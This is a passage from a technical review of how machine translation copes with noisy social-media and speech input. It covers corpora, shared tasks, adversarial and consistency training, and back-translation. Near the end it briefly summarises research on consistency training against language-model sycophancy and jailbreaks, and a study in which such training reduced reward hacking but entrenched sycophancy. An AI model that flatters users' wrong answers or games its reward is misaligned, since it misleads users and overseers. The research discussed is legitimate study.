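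The sentences that the model still mistranslated after fine-tuning support the same conclusion. For example, the French *Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?* means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" The original model's translation began "I do not know what is going on in the metro", and the fine-tuned model's was "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?" The French sentence is hard because it uses an idiom and conversational word order. It contains no misspelling, so training on typos would not teach a model to translate it.

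More capable models also benefit from the Reddit data. Peters and Martins fine-tuned two later models on the French and English pairs, which raised the models' COMET scores by 1.6 to 1.9 points.

### The robustness competitions

In 2019, WMT held its first competition on robustness, using new Reddit comments collected in the same way as MTNT. Eleven teams submitted 23 systems. According to Li and colleagues, all the systems improved greatly on the organisers' baseline, the best by 22.3 BLEU.

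Much of the improvement came from better general training. The team from Charles University in Prague started with a large Transformer trained only on ordinary text, which already scored more than 10 points above the baseline. A small set of translated comments helps a strong model much less than a weak one. Fine-tuning on MTNT added a little over 2 points to the Prague model, compared with about 8 points for the older baseline models. A team from the Japanese company NTT gained 1.2 points from fine-tuning for English to Japanese and lost 0.3 for Japanese to English.

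Naver Labs Europe had the highest BLEU score in every translation direction. Removing bad sentence pairs from the training data raised its score by more than 5 points. The team also made a noisy copy of the training data by replacing random words with misspelled or informal variants. It kept the original translations and tagged each altered sentence so that the model could distinguish it from unaltered text. This is black-box adversarial training with reused translations. However, the team did not report in detail how much each technique contributed, so its win is weak evidence for noise training.

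Carnegie Mellon University's system first rewrote the noisy French as clean French, then translated it using both versions. To train the system, the team needed each noisy sentence matched with a clean version and a translation. It had no such sets, so it generated the missing parts by machine. The team concluded that its gains seemed to come from the additional data rather than the rewriting step.

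A second competition in 2020 drew 59 submissions from 11 teams. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes its test sets, which paired English with German and Japanese. The teams had a small amount of similar training data for some test sets and none for others. Developers usually have none when their users write in ways nobody has translated before. Human judges also looked for "catastrophic errors", which an average score can easily hide. Translating "good morning" as "attack them" in one post hardly changes the BLEU score of a thousand sentences.

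An overall score also doesn't show which difficulties a system can handle, so *PheMT* (2020) sorts its test sentences from user-generated text by the type of phenomenon they contain.

### Real errors from speech recognition

Recorded speech can provide the clean original that noisy typed text usually lacks. Some collections of recorded talks include the audio, a transcript written by a person, and a translation of that transcript. A developer can run a speech recogniser on the audio to get a second transcript, which contains the recogniser's mistakes. If the speaker says "see you next week" and the recogniser outputs "see you next weak", the developer has a real error (x'), the correct sentence (x) and a gold translation (y). The recording shows what the speaker said, so y is the right target for x' as well.

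These pairs can include errors that produce real words, which the usual safeguard for synthetic typos excludes. The recogniser determines how often "week" turns into "weak", so such confusions are as common in the training data as they will be in use if the recogniser and the speakers stay much the same.

When the recogniser misses a phrase, the gold translation still contains it, so training on that pair teaches the model to add words that the source doesn't support. Transcribers may also tidy up hesitations and false starts, in which case some differences between the two transcripts are not recognition errors. The method also needs recordings, which most text doesn't have, but developers can instead imitate a recogniser's errors in clean text. Peters and Martins cite a 2021 model of recognition errors by Martucci and colleagues as an example of synthetic noise made to resemble natural noise.

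### A corpus with all three parts

Peters and Martins wrote in March 2024 that an ideal corpus of typed text would have a noisy source, a version cleaned by a person, and a gold translation. Researchers could then score the translations of both versions against the same reference, and the difference in scores would show the effect of the noise alone. Peters and Martins knew of no such corpus, so they used MTNT, which has no clean versions, and a collection of corrected tweets, which has no translations.

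A corpus that fits their description had appeared three months earlier. For *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) collected 1,922 English sentences from Reddit. They searched for spellings such as "ppl", "gr8" and "alot", filtered the posts with a classifier trained to recognise non-standard language, and chose the final passages by hand. Bawden then wrote a normalised version of every sentence, asking people who knew the subject, such as video gamers, when the meaning was unclear. For example, "btw I wud prefer them rlly quick" became "By the way, I would prefer them really quick." Professionals translated the sentences into French, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Russian.

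The systems entered in WMT's 2023 general competition translated both versions. The table shows COMET scores, multiplied by 100, for some of the English-to-German systems. Names beginning with "Online" stand for translation services that the organisers kept anonymous.

| System | Normalised source | Original source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 3.2 |
| Online-B | 86.7 | 81.5 | 5.2 |
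| NLLB | 83.7 | 78.3 | 5.4 |
| Online-W | 89.2 | 80.9 | 8.3 |
| AIRC | 77.9 | 66.9 | 11.0 |
| Online-M | 84.7 | 71.4 | 13.3 |

The scores on normalised text would be a poor guide for choosing a system to translate Reddit posts. Online-W was the best of these systems on normalised sentences but came third on the originals. Online-M beat NLLB by a point on normalised sentences but trailed it by almost seven on the originals. GPT-4's score dropped the least from normalised to original sentences in all four languages for which Bawden and Sagot report COMET scores, but they warn that its training data may have included the Reddit posts.

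Bawden and Sagot also labelled the non-standard features of each sentence. Only 14% of the sentences contain an ordinary spelling error. About another 14% contain spellings based on sound, such as "QWESHCHUN" for "question", and more than half have unusual capitals. The weaker systems had most trouble with spellings that produce rare or unknown words, such as "wud" for "would" and "nvr" for "never". On sentences with sound-based spellings, AIRC scored 52.2 for German, compared with 66.9 on the whole set, while GPT-4 scored 81.2, compared with 83.7.

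RoCS-MT therefore meets Peters and Martins' request only as a test set. It is too small to train a model from scratch, and training on it would spoil it as a test. Its gold translations also differ from those in MTNT, because the translators could see the original posts but were told to translate the normalised sentences into standard language. The references therefore fit the clean version exactly, but for the noisy version they reflect a decision about what a good translation should look like.

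For example, one of the sentences contains "moooorrreeee", which most systems copied unchanged into their German output. GPT-4 wrote *viiiieeeel*, a lengthened form of the German for "much". Many readers would call this the best solution, but the reference has no lengthened word, so the extra letters can only lower the score. Bawden and Sagot acknowledge that scores based on their references may underrate systems that produce non-standard language.

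### What is a correct translation of noisy text?

Human translators do not all follow the same rules. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the translation guidelines for four collections of social media text: RoCS-MT, FooTweets (English tweets about the 2014 football World Cup, translated into German), and two French-to-English collections, MMTC and PFSMB. Where the written guidelines for FooTweets and PFSMB did not cover a feature, Nishimwe and colleagues inferred the rule from the translations.

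They distinguish three main treatments. A translator can normalise a feature by using standard language, copy it unchanged, or transfer it by finding an equivalent in the other language, as when English "LOL" becomes French "MDR" (*mort de rire*, "dying of laughter").

| Feature of the source | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors | normalise | normalise | normalise | normalise |
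| Lengthened words ("niceeee") | normalise | transfer | transfer | transfer |
| Unusual capitals ("NOPE") | normalise | transfer | transfer | transfer |
| Abbreviations ("gonna", "u") | normalise | normalise | normalise | transfer |
| Acronyms ("TBH") | normalise, if natural | normalise, if natural | transfer | transfer |
| Unusual punctuation | normalise | copy | copy | copy |

The purpose of a collection explains some of these choices. FooTweets was built to study the feelings expressed in tweets, so its translators had reason to keep the liveliness of "niceeee" in translation. Bawden and Sagot wanted to compare systems fairly, and preserving every oddity would have forced the translators into arbitrary decisions, such as which letter of the French word to get wrong when the English word has a typo, or how many letters to repeat in a lengthened one. Some features have no counterpart in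 the other language, such as the French slang that reverses syllables and turns *louche* ("shady") into *chelou*.

All four collections correct spelling and grammar, so adversarial training can reuse the clean sentence's translation for ordinary typos and still follow all four sets of guidelines. But when a program puts a sentence into capitals or repeats letters, as Michel and colleagues' program does when it turns "the" into "theee", reusing the translation teaches the model to drop the emphasis. That follows the guidelines for RoCS-MT but conflicts with the other three.

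MTNT gives no details of any instructions to its translators, so a developer who fine-tunes on it cannot know which style the model will learn. Nishimwe and colleagues report that Bolding and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to remove noise from MTNT's translations, on the view that a good model should turn a noisy source into a clean translation. If a developer combines two collections, and one translates "mdr" as "lol" while the other spells the laughter out, the model learns an average of the two, just as it did when two original sentences led to the same x'.

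Nishimwe and colleagues tested how much the guidelines affect scores by putting them in the prompts of three language models. The clearest results came from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On MMTC, guidelines raised its COMET score by up to 9 points, mainly because it stopped leaving out the user names at the start of tweets. On RoCS-MT, the matching guidelines added only 0.2 points, and those from the other three collections lowered the score. Without guidelines, Gemma already wrote much as the RoCS-MT translators did. Tower, which is specialised in translation, largely did not follow the guidelines, and Llama 3.1 refused to translate up to 8% of the texts in some collections, often because they contained swearing.

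Style guidelines did not help Gemma translate unfamiliar words. One French writer typed *stoplé* for *s'il te plaît* ("please"), and Gemma translated it as "stopped" with and without the guidelines. Trying to preserve the style sometimes introduced mistakes. In another sentence, Gemma translated *mtn* (*maintenant*, "now") as "rn now", which is redundant because "rn" already means "right now", and the sentence's score fell from 85.5 to 79.8.

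Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Translationese*, go further and question whether a translation system should correct its input at all. A language learner might want the translation to reflect their grammatical mistakes. A poet may have chosen a strange word order for its rhythm. And a system should not quietly change "the man bit the dog", which is unlikely but clear, into the more likely "the dog bit the man".

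They rearranged the words of English sentences in 16 ways and translated the results into seven languages with widely used Transformer models. Two scores compare each output with a different target:

robustness = similarity between the translation of x' and the gold translation of x

faithfulness = similarity between the translation of x' and the gold translation of x with its words rearranged by the same rule

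The outputs were closer to the original gold translation for every language and type of rearrangement. Parthasarathi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models pull unusual language towards the norm, and that training for robustness will make this worse.

The worry is reasonable, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Randomly shuffling an English sentence and its German translation does not put matching words in matching places, so even a perfectly literal translator would get a low faithfulness score. It is also hard to say what a faithful translation of "live to place decent a find n't could he said Tom" would be. The scores are misleading in another way when swapping two nouns reverses who did what to whom. Output that still matches the original translation then counts as robust, although it mistranslates the new sentence, which is the same error as training a model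 to translate "she" as "he".

The argument is stronger for slang and tone, where newer systems still fall short. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) gives an example with two Chinese sentences that have the same meaning, one formal and one in social media style. A translation model rendered the formal sentence well in Japanese but lost the slang and tone of the other. Good reference translations for such text are hard to collect in large numbers because annotators must speak both languages and know current social media expressions.

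## Can the model's own translation of the clean sentence be the target?

The model's own translation of the clean sentence can partly serve as the target. A model usually translates a clean sentence better than a misspelled copy of it, so a developer can train the model to give the same output for both, which is called consistency training. This needs no gold translation, so it can use text that nobody has translated. But the model's mistakes on the clean sentence become part of the target, and someone still has to supply the clean sentence.

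The target can be either the model's probabilities for each next word or a finished translation.

### Virtual adversarial training

In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) developed a method of the first sort for classifying images. Ordinary adversarial training compares the model's output for an altered image with the correct label. Their method instead compares it with the probabilities the current model gives for the unaltered image. They call these probabilities "virtual" labels and argue that these labels should be close to the true ones if the model has learned from enough labelled examples.

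The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one set of probabilities, q, departs from another, p:

KL(p || q) = the sum, over all possible outputs k, of p(k) × log(p(k) / q(k))

It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. As in ordinary adversarial training, a search for a harmful change alternates with an update of the parameters. The search looks for the change r, no longer than a chosen limit ε, that makes

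KL(p(·|x) || p(·|x + r))

as large as possible. The update then lowers

loss(x, y; θ) + α · KL(p(·|x; θ̂) || p(·|x + r; θ))

Here θ̂ is a copy of the current parameters that stays fixed during the update, so only the output for the altered input changes. Without the fixed copy, the model could also reduce the divergence by making its output for the clean input worse. The label y appears only in the first term, so an example without a label can still contribute through the second.

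The search can't simply follow the gradient, as the methods for ordinary adversarial training do. When r is zero, the two inputs are the same and so are the outputs, which makes the divergence zero. It can never be lower than that, so this point is a minimum, and at a minimum every slope is zero. The situation resembles standing at the bottom of a bowl whose sides are steeper in some directions than in others. The ground underfoot is flat, and only its curvature shows where the steep sides are. For small changes,

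KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature. The most harmful r points in the direction of greatest curvature, which is the dominant eigenvector of H. Computing H itself would be impractical. For a sentence of 20 words with 512 numbers per word vector, it would have about 105 million entries.

Power iteration finds the direction without computing H. It takes a random direction d, multiplies it by H, scales the result back to length one and repeats. Each multiplication stretches d most in the direction of greatest curvature. If the curvature is ten times as great in one direction as in another, a d that starts with equal parts of both has them in a ratio of 10 to 1 after one round and 100 to 1 after two.

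To get the product Hd, the program takes a tiny step of length ξ away from zero, along d, and computes the gradient there. Since the slope at zero is zero, the slope at this new point is approximately ξHd, and the scaling removes the factor ξ. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to one millionth and found that a single round was enough. One training step then runs as follows:

1. The program runs the model on x and stores the output probabilities.
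2. It runs the model on x + ξd, with d random, and computes the gradient of the divergence.
3. It scales this gradient to length ε, which gives r.
4. It runs the model on x + r and updates the parameters to lower the divergence, together with the ordinary loss where a label exists.

This takes up to three times as much computation as ordinary training. The approximation also gives r and −r the same divergence, although the true values can differ. In *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) therefore compute the divergence for both and keep the larger.

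With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the method reached an error rate of 1.36%, compared with 6.81% for training on random changes. Kim and colleagues explain this by showing that the method pushes the boundaries between classes away from regions with many examples. That helps if each class forms its own cluster, as the ten digits do. Text fits this pattern less well, because a word is surrounded by other words as well as by its own misspellings. For example, "nacht" and "nackt" differ by one letter but need different translations.

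There is also no way to add a small r to a letter or a word, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, added it to the word vectors. With 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled film reviews, this lowered the error in classifying reviews as favourable or unfavourable from 7.39% to 5.91%. The altered vectors don't match any word that a person could type, so the paper recommends the method only for improving a classifier in general, not as a defence against harmful input. To protect against typos, a developer can replace x + r with an actual misspelled sentence x' and lower the divergence between the outputs for x and x'.

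### Agreement and correctness

Suppose there are three candidates for the next word, A, B and C. The model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when the source is clean, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 when it contains a typo. The divergence is

0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) = 0.39 − 0.14 − 0.07 = 0.18

Consistency training moves the second set of probabilities towards the first. Whether this improves the translation depends on which word is right. The table shows the loss against the gold translation for the sentence with the typo.

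| Correct word | Loss before training | Loss once the outputs agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| C | 1.61 | 2.30 |

If C is correct, the training does harm, because it lowers the probability of the right word from 0.2 to 0.1. The divergence falls to zero, while the loss against the gold translation rises to 2.30. The consistency loss then can't correct the error, because both outputs are wrong in the same way. Training against the gold translation would keep raising the probability of C.

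The training still helps on average if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose A is correct in 70% of such cases, B in 20% and C in 10%. The average loss against the gold translation then falls by 0.18, which equals the divergence. The two are equal for any probabilities, because the divergence is defined as the average difference between the two losses when the correct words follow the clean probabilities. The gain becomes less reliable as the model's accuracy on clean text falls.

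With this target, the model's score on clean text is also a rough ceiling for its score on noisy text, because even translating every noisy sentence exactly as it translates the clean version would only make the two scores equal.

Consistency training, like reusing the gold translation, assumes that the noise doesn't change the sentence's meaning. If the program that adds noise turns "he" into "she", the model learns to translate "she" as if it were "he", whether the target comes from a person or from the model.

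### Whose prefix?

A classifier chooses among a few labels, but a translation model chooses among whole sentences. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, there are about 10⁹² possible sequences of 20 words, far too many to compare one by one. The divergence can, however, be split up in the same way as the probability of a translation:

KL for whole translations = the average, over translations drawn from P(· | x), of the sum of the KLs for each next word

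Each next-word comparison needs a target prefix, and the formula uses prefixes from the model's own translations of the clean sentence. In practice, a program uses a single prefix for both versions of the source.

Taking the prefix from the gold translation is the quicker option. In the Finnish example, the decoder would receive "It certainly" and predict the next word twice, once with *tuntuu* in the source and once with *tumtuu*. The gold translation is no longer the target, but the method still needs it for the prefix, so it can't use untranslated text.

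With a generated prefix, the model first translates the clean sentence, perhaps as "It certainly seems very likely", and the program compares the two outputs after each of these words. This removes the need for y, but it takes longer because the model has to produce the prefix word by word, whereas a Transformer can process all positions of a known translation at once. If the generated translation goes wrong early, the mistake affects all later comparisons. The prefix should therefore come from the clean sentence, since agreement about what follows a mistranslation such as "It will probably darken" is of little use.

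### Results with gold prefixes

Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019), in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, brought virtual adversarial training to translation. They trained only on sentences with gold translations, about 189,000 pairs for English and German, all from TED talks. Their experiments therefore compare two kinds of target on the same data, and don't show what untranslated text could add. They moved the word vectors of the source, of the target prefix, or of both. An ordinary Transformer scored 29.15 BLEU on the 2013 test set and 25.19 on the 2014 one. These are the scores with adversarial training, averaged over five models:

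| Vectors moved | Gold target, 2013 | Model's probabilities, 2013 | Gold target, 2014 | Model's probabilities, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 29.04 | 29.95 | 25.16 | 26.00 |
| Prefix | 28.95 | 29.62 | 25.75 | 25.88 |
| Both | 29.61 | 30.13 | 25.78 | 26.06 |

The model's own probabilities were the better target in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. With an older recurrent design (LSTM), they were better in only four of six, although Sato and colleagues call the advantage consistent. They attribute it to "label leaking", a problem known from image recognition. When the search uses the correct answer to choose the change, the change contains information about that answer, and a model can learn to rely on it. A search that uses only the model's output avoids this because it doesn't use the correct answer.

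Virtual adversarial training raised the Transformer's scores by 0.7 to 1.2 points across four translation directions. When the training data also included machine-made sentence pairs, the gains were 0.9 to 1.7 points. All these tests used clean text.

Takase and Kiyono later tested the method on noisy input, in the comparison with random replacement described earlier. Their adversarial training used this divergence as its loss, although by their account the gold translation still guided the search. When a tenth of the source words were replaced at random, the adversarially trained model and the ordinary one both kept 66% of their clean score, so adversarial training had not made the model less sensitive to noise. The model trained on replacements with similar words kept 85%. Small movements of the word vectors seem too unlike word replacements to prepare a model for them.

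### Adversarial stability training

In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Cheng, Tu and colleagues combined a consistency loss with gold translations. (Cheng developed the doubly adversarial method a year later.) The team first replaced one word in each Chinese test sentence with a synonym, which changed 70% of their model's English translations. For example, the model translated one sentence as "They are not afraid of difficulties to make Go AI", but when a synonym replaced the Chinese for "not afraid", the translation left out the difficulties.

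Their method, adversarial stability training, adds up three losses:

| Loss | What it does | Needs y? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, −log P(y given x) | Makes the gold translation probable for the clean sentence | Yes |
| Noisy loss, −log P(y given x') | Makes the gold translation probable for the altered sentence | Yes |
| Invariance loss | Makes the encoder's vectors for x and x' hard to tell apart | No |

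The invariance loss uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to classify the encoder's output as coming from a clean or an altered sentence. The encoder is trained to make this classification less accurate. After about 100,000 steps, the discriminator did no better than chance.

To measure what each loss contributes, Cheng and colleagues trained Chinese-to-English models with different combinations and scored them on clean validation text.

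| Losses in training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.38 |
| Ordinary and invariance | 41.91 |
| Noisy | 42.20 |
| Ordinary and noisy | 42.93 |
| All three | 43.57 |

Adding the invariance loss, which doesn't need a gold translation, raised the score on clean text by 0.5 to 0.6 points. That is about a third of the 1.6 to 1.7 points gained by adding the noisy loss, which does need one. The paper doesn't give the separate contributions for noisy text.

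The noise tests used models trained with all three losses. One model was trained on sentences with a fifth of their words replaced by similar ones, and another on sentences with small random changes to every word vector. The table shows what share of its clean score each model kept after five changes to every test sentence.

| Training | Five words replaced | Five words deleted | Five swaps of neighbouring words |
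|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 69% | 80% |
| Replaced words | 70% | 73% | 83% |
| Changed vectors | 55% | 70% | 81% |

Training on replaced words protected well against replaced words and slightly against the other changes. The model trained on changed vectors had the highest score on clean text, 44.44, but was almost as sensitive as the ordinary model. This matches Takase and Kiyono's result. None of the tests included typos or errors that people had made.

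### Testing consistency on social media text

Xu, Aw and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations*, tested a similar idea on real posts. They replace a tenth of the source words with made-up ones, drawn from 10,000 meaningless entries added to the vocabulary. An extra layer learns to turn the altered sentence's vectors back into those of the clean sentence, and its loss is the squared distance between its output and the clean vectors. Computing this loss requires no translation, but the training as a whole still uses gold translations. They also alter the target side by replacing some words' vectors with an average of similar ones.

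The method raised the Chinese to English score on 2,000 social media sentences from 22.4 to 24.0 BLEU. For French to English, it raised the scores on two sets of Reddit comments by 1.3 and 1.1 points. Made-up words helped nearly twice as much as the other alterations in the comparison, including random real words. Xu and colleagues suspect that a random real word in the wrong context spoils what the model has learned about that word. Other developers allow only typos that produce non-words to avoid the same danger.

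The size of the gain depends on the form of the consistency loss. A discriminator like the one in adversarial stability training gave smaller gains than the additional layer on all three social media test sets. Requiring the network's existing vectors to match, without an additional layer, lowered scores by at least 0.4 points. The method helped less in a stronger system trained on 25 million sentence pairs and then on 125,000 pairs from social media, raising the score by only 0.26 points, from 40.56 to 40.82.

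### Whole translations as targets

A finished translation is a simpler target than a set of probabilities, because it fits into ordinary training without any new loss:

1. A teacher model translates the clean sentence x, giving ŷ.
2. A program adds noise to x, giving x'.
3. A student model trains on the pair (x', ŷ) with the usual cross-entropy loss, and ŷ also supplies the target prefix.

If the teacher and the student are the same model, this is self-training. The teacher can also be a larger or slower model that translates clean text better than the student does, in which case the student may improve on clean text too. Cheng and colleagues mention a version that trains the model's output probabilities for the noisy sentence to match those for the clean one, but their experiments used the gold translation.

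In the Finnish example, the teacher's translation is "It certainly seems very likely". It differs from the reference but is still a good target for the sentence with *tumtuu*. A developer could produce millions of such pairs from untranslated Finnish text, choosing text on the subjects users write about.

A finished translation is a more extreme target than a set of probabilities because it discards the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher gives words A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the translation contains A, training uses 1, 0 and 0 instead. This makes the target as good as a gold one when A is correct, but when C is correct, the right word's probability in the target falls from 0.1 to 0.

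Using ŷ as the target also makes it easier to search for harmful changes. The divergence has zero gradient at the clean sentence, so the straight-line estimate scores every replacement word zero. The loss −log P(ŷ | x) is usually not at a minimum there, because other inputs could make ŷ more probable. A developer can therefore run the gradient searches of ordinary adversarial training with ŷ in place of y.

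### Copied errors

The most serious weakness of this approach is that the student learns the teacher's mistakes. For example, Michel and Neubig's model mistranslated the French Reddit comment about sulking in the underground, which contained no misspelling. If a program added typos to the French and used that translation as the target, the model would learn to repeat the mistake on every misspelled version. Training on the same typos with a gold translation would have helped to correct the mistake.

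The harm depends on the kind of error. Training tends to remove errors the model makes only on noisy sentences, because the clean translation doesn't contain them. Errors it also makes on clean sentences remain, and may become harder to remove because the model has been trained to produce them. Removing bad translations before training reduces the problem, but finding them requires a bilingual person or a score that works without a reference.

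### Collapse

A consistency loss alone can't rule out a model that gives every sentence the same translation, because the divergence between its outputs for x and x' would always be zero. The ordinary loss on gold pairs rules it out, since that one translation would be wrong for nearly all of them. Training for consistency therefore still requires some gold translations, though not of the noisy sentences.

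Keeping the targets fixed throughout training also helps. If the teacher translates all the clean sentences before training begins, different sentences have different targets, so giving every sentence the same output would produce a high loss. The risk is greater when the targets come from the model while it is still training. In virtual adversarial training, the copy θ̂ stays fixed for only one update, so the targets can drift from one update to the next.

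A model can also satisfy a consistency loss by making its word vectors so large that a change of length ε no longer matters, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow point out. They prevent this by rescaling the vectors to a standard size. Even when a model doesn't do this, a consistency loss can make its answers more consistent but lower its overall performance. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which proposes a method for making language models less sensitive to the wording of a prompt, cites a 2024 finding that an earlier consistency loss had this effect.

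### The clean sentence

Consistency training doesn't need a gold translation, but it still needs a clean version of the source sentence, which real posts lack. Using the model's own translation of the noisy post as the target would only reinforce what the model already does. For example, Gemma 2 translated *stoplé* ("please") as "stopped", and training on that output would not teach it what the word means.

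A person can write the missing clean version, as Bawden did for RoCS-MT. The writer has to understand the slang but doesn't need to know the target language, so this should be cheaper than translation. Unlike a gold translation, the same clean version also works for every target language.

Speech suits this approach best because a human transcript and a speech recogniser's output for the same recording already provide the clean and noisy versions. The model's translation of the transcript can be the target for the recogniser's output, so any recording with an accurate transcript can be used for training, even without a gold translation.

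### Consistency training in language models

Developers of general language models now use the same method against unwanted influences in a prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The clean prompt is a multiple-choice question, and the altered prompt adds a remark that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. The model answers the clean prompt and is then trained for one pass to give the same answer to the altered one. This is self-training with whole outputs as targets. A second method instead trains the model to produce similar internal vectors for the two prompts, much like the encoder losses in translation.

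The table shows how often three models avoided the user's wrong answer, and how the first method affected their accuracy on unaltered questions.

| Model | Avoided wrong answer, before | After, same output | After, similar vectors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
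| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it agreed with users' mistakes more often than before. In another experiment, on harmful requests, training on answers from a model only one generation older sometimes worked as well as training on the student's own answers. In translation, too, a weak teacher would probably do more damage than one that nearly matches the student.

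The paper acknowledges that the method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, training could make the model consistently unsafe. To prevent this in the experiment on harmful requests, the authors kept only prompts that the model had handled safely in their clean form. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of its input. A translation model could then overlook a real difference between two similar words.

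In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to show particular faults and then applied seven consistency methods. The consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, but it more often increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of the runs, depending on the method. They propose that consistency training tends to remove faults that come and go with small changes to the input and to strengthen faults that are stable. If so, it should remove translation errors caused by typos but not those caused by unknown idioms.

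Africa and Mani also prove a result about programs that generate k candidates and keep the highest-scoring one as the training target. Selection helps if higher-scoring candidates are less likely to be faulty. If they are more likely to be faulty, the chosen target is more likely to be faulty than a random candidate, and the risk never falls as k grows. Likewise, when a teacher keeps its most probable translation, selection improves the targets only if its most probable translations are also the better ones.

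In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) also train for consistency, teaching language models to respond alike to prompts that are translations of one another. They report improvements across 26 languages. Their objective includes a penalty, also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving away from a fixed copy of the model. This discourages collapse, because a constant output would be far from what the fixed copy produces. Their paired prompts differ in language, though, not in how well they are typed.

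## Can translating in the reverse direction supply the missing pairs?

Translating in the reverse direction, known as back-translation, can supply millions of training pairs with human-written targets. However, the source side of these pairs is machine output, so its errors differ from those that people make. To improve an English-to-German model, a developer collects untranslated German text and uses a German-to-English model to translate it into English. The English-to-German model then trains with the machine's English as the source and the original German as the target. A program can add errors to the English to prepare the model for noise.

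Back-translation provides new sentence pairs that a developer can make noisy without hiring a translator, but it doesn't provide a translation of any particular noisy post. It also needs some gold translations, because the reverse model usually learns from parallel data.

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, brought the method from older statistical systems to neural ones. They added 3.6 million German news sentences, back-translated into English, to 4.2 million ordinary pairs, which raised the English-to-German score on a news test from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU. Pairing German sentences with a single dummy word instead of an English translation raised it only to 23.2, so most of the gain depended on having an English source sentence, even a machine-translated one.

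### One sentence, step by step

An example from *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) shows how a noisy pair comes about:

1. A program takes the German sentence *Diese gegensätzlichen Auffassungen von Fairness liegen nicht nur der politischen Debatte zugrunde*. A human translation is "These competing principles of fairness underlie not only the political debate", but back-translation doesn't use it.
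2. A German-to-English model translates the sentence as "These conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely based on the political debate."
3. A program adds noise. In this study, it deleted some words, replaced others with a filler and moved words by up to three positions, which gave "conflicting BLANK interpretations BLANK are of not BLANK based on the political debate". A program that imitates typos might write "conflictng interpretatoins" instead.
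4. The English-to-German model trains on the noisy English, x', with the German sentence from step 1 as the target, y.

The English already contained a mistake before the program added any noise. In the German sentence, the views of fairness underlie more than the political debate, but in the machine's English they are based on more than the political debate. The German is still a good sentence, but it does not correctly translate the English. If the reverse model often makes this mistake, the forward model will learn to confuse "based on" with "underlie", much as a model learns to confuse "nacht" with "nackt" when a program turns one into the other.

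Most errors in the source do less harm than errors in the target, which the forward model learns to copy. If the reverse model produces a garbled source sentence that nobody would type, training on it mainly affects how the forward model translates similar garbled sentences.

### Errors in the source and errors in the target

Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, compared back-translation with its opposite, self-training on machine-translated targets. They generated each kind of data with a weaker and a stronger model, then measured how much more the final model improved with the stronger model's data.

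| Languages | Machine-made side | Generating model, weaker to stronger | Average gain in final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian to English | Source | 12 to 18 BLEU | 4.7 |
| Estonian to English | Target | 15 to 17 BLEU | 3.2 |
| Finnish to English | Source | 17 to 26 BLEU | 1.1 |
| Finnish to English | Target | 17 to 23 BLEU | 2.0 |

When the machine wrote the targets rather than the sources, each point of improvement in the generating model raised the final model's score two to three times as much. BLEU scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, but both experiments suggest that poor translations do more damage as targets than as sources. Sennrich and colleagues also found that back-translation works even with a mediocre reverse model. Improving the reverse model from 22.3 to 28.3 BLEU raised the forward model's score only from 26.0 to 26.6, compared with 23.6 without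 back-translation.

Human-written targets also seem to make the output more natural. In a study by Bogoychev and Sennrich, four native English speakers rated translations from French on a scale of 1 to 5. For texts originally written in French, fluency was rated 3.87 with ordinary training, 4.05 with back-translation and 3.60 with machine-made targets. Accuracy ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.18, with no significant difference.

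The BLEU scores are quite different because they depend on which language the test text was first written in. On the 2012 news test, back-translation raised the score from 34.5 to 39.0 for French sentences that had been translated from English, but lowered it from 37.3 to 34.6 for sentences originally written in French. Back-translated training data resembles the first group, since its source side is also a translation. The posts that users want to translate belong to the second group, so a high score on a mixed test set may overstate the benefit for those posts. But the human ratings suggest that the drop in BLEU doesn't reflect a real loss of accuracy.

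### Does adding noise help?

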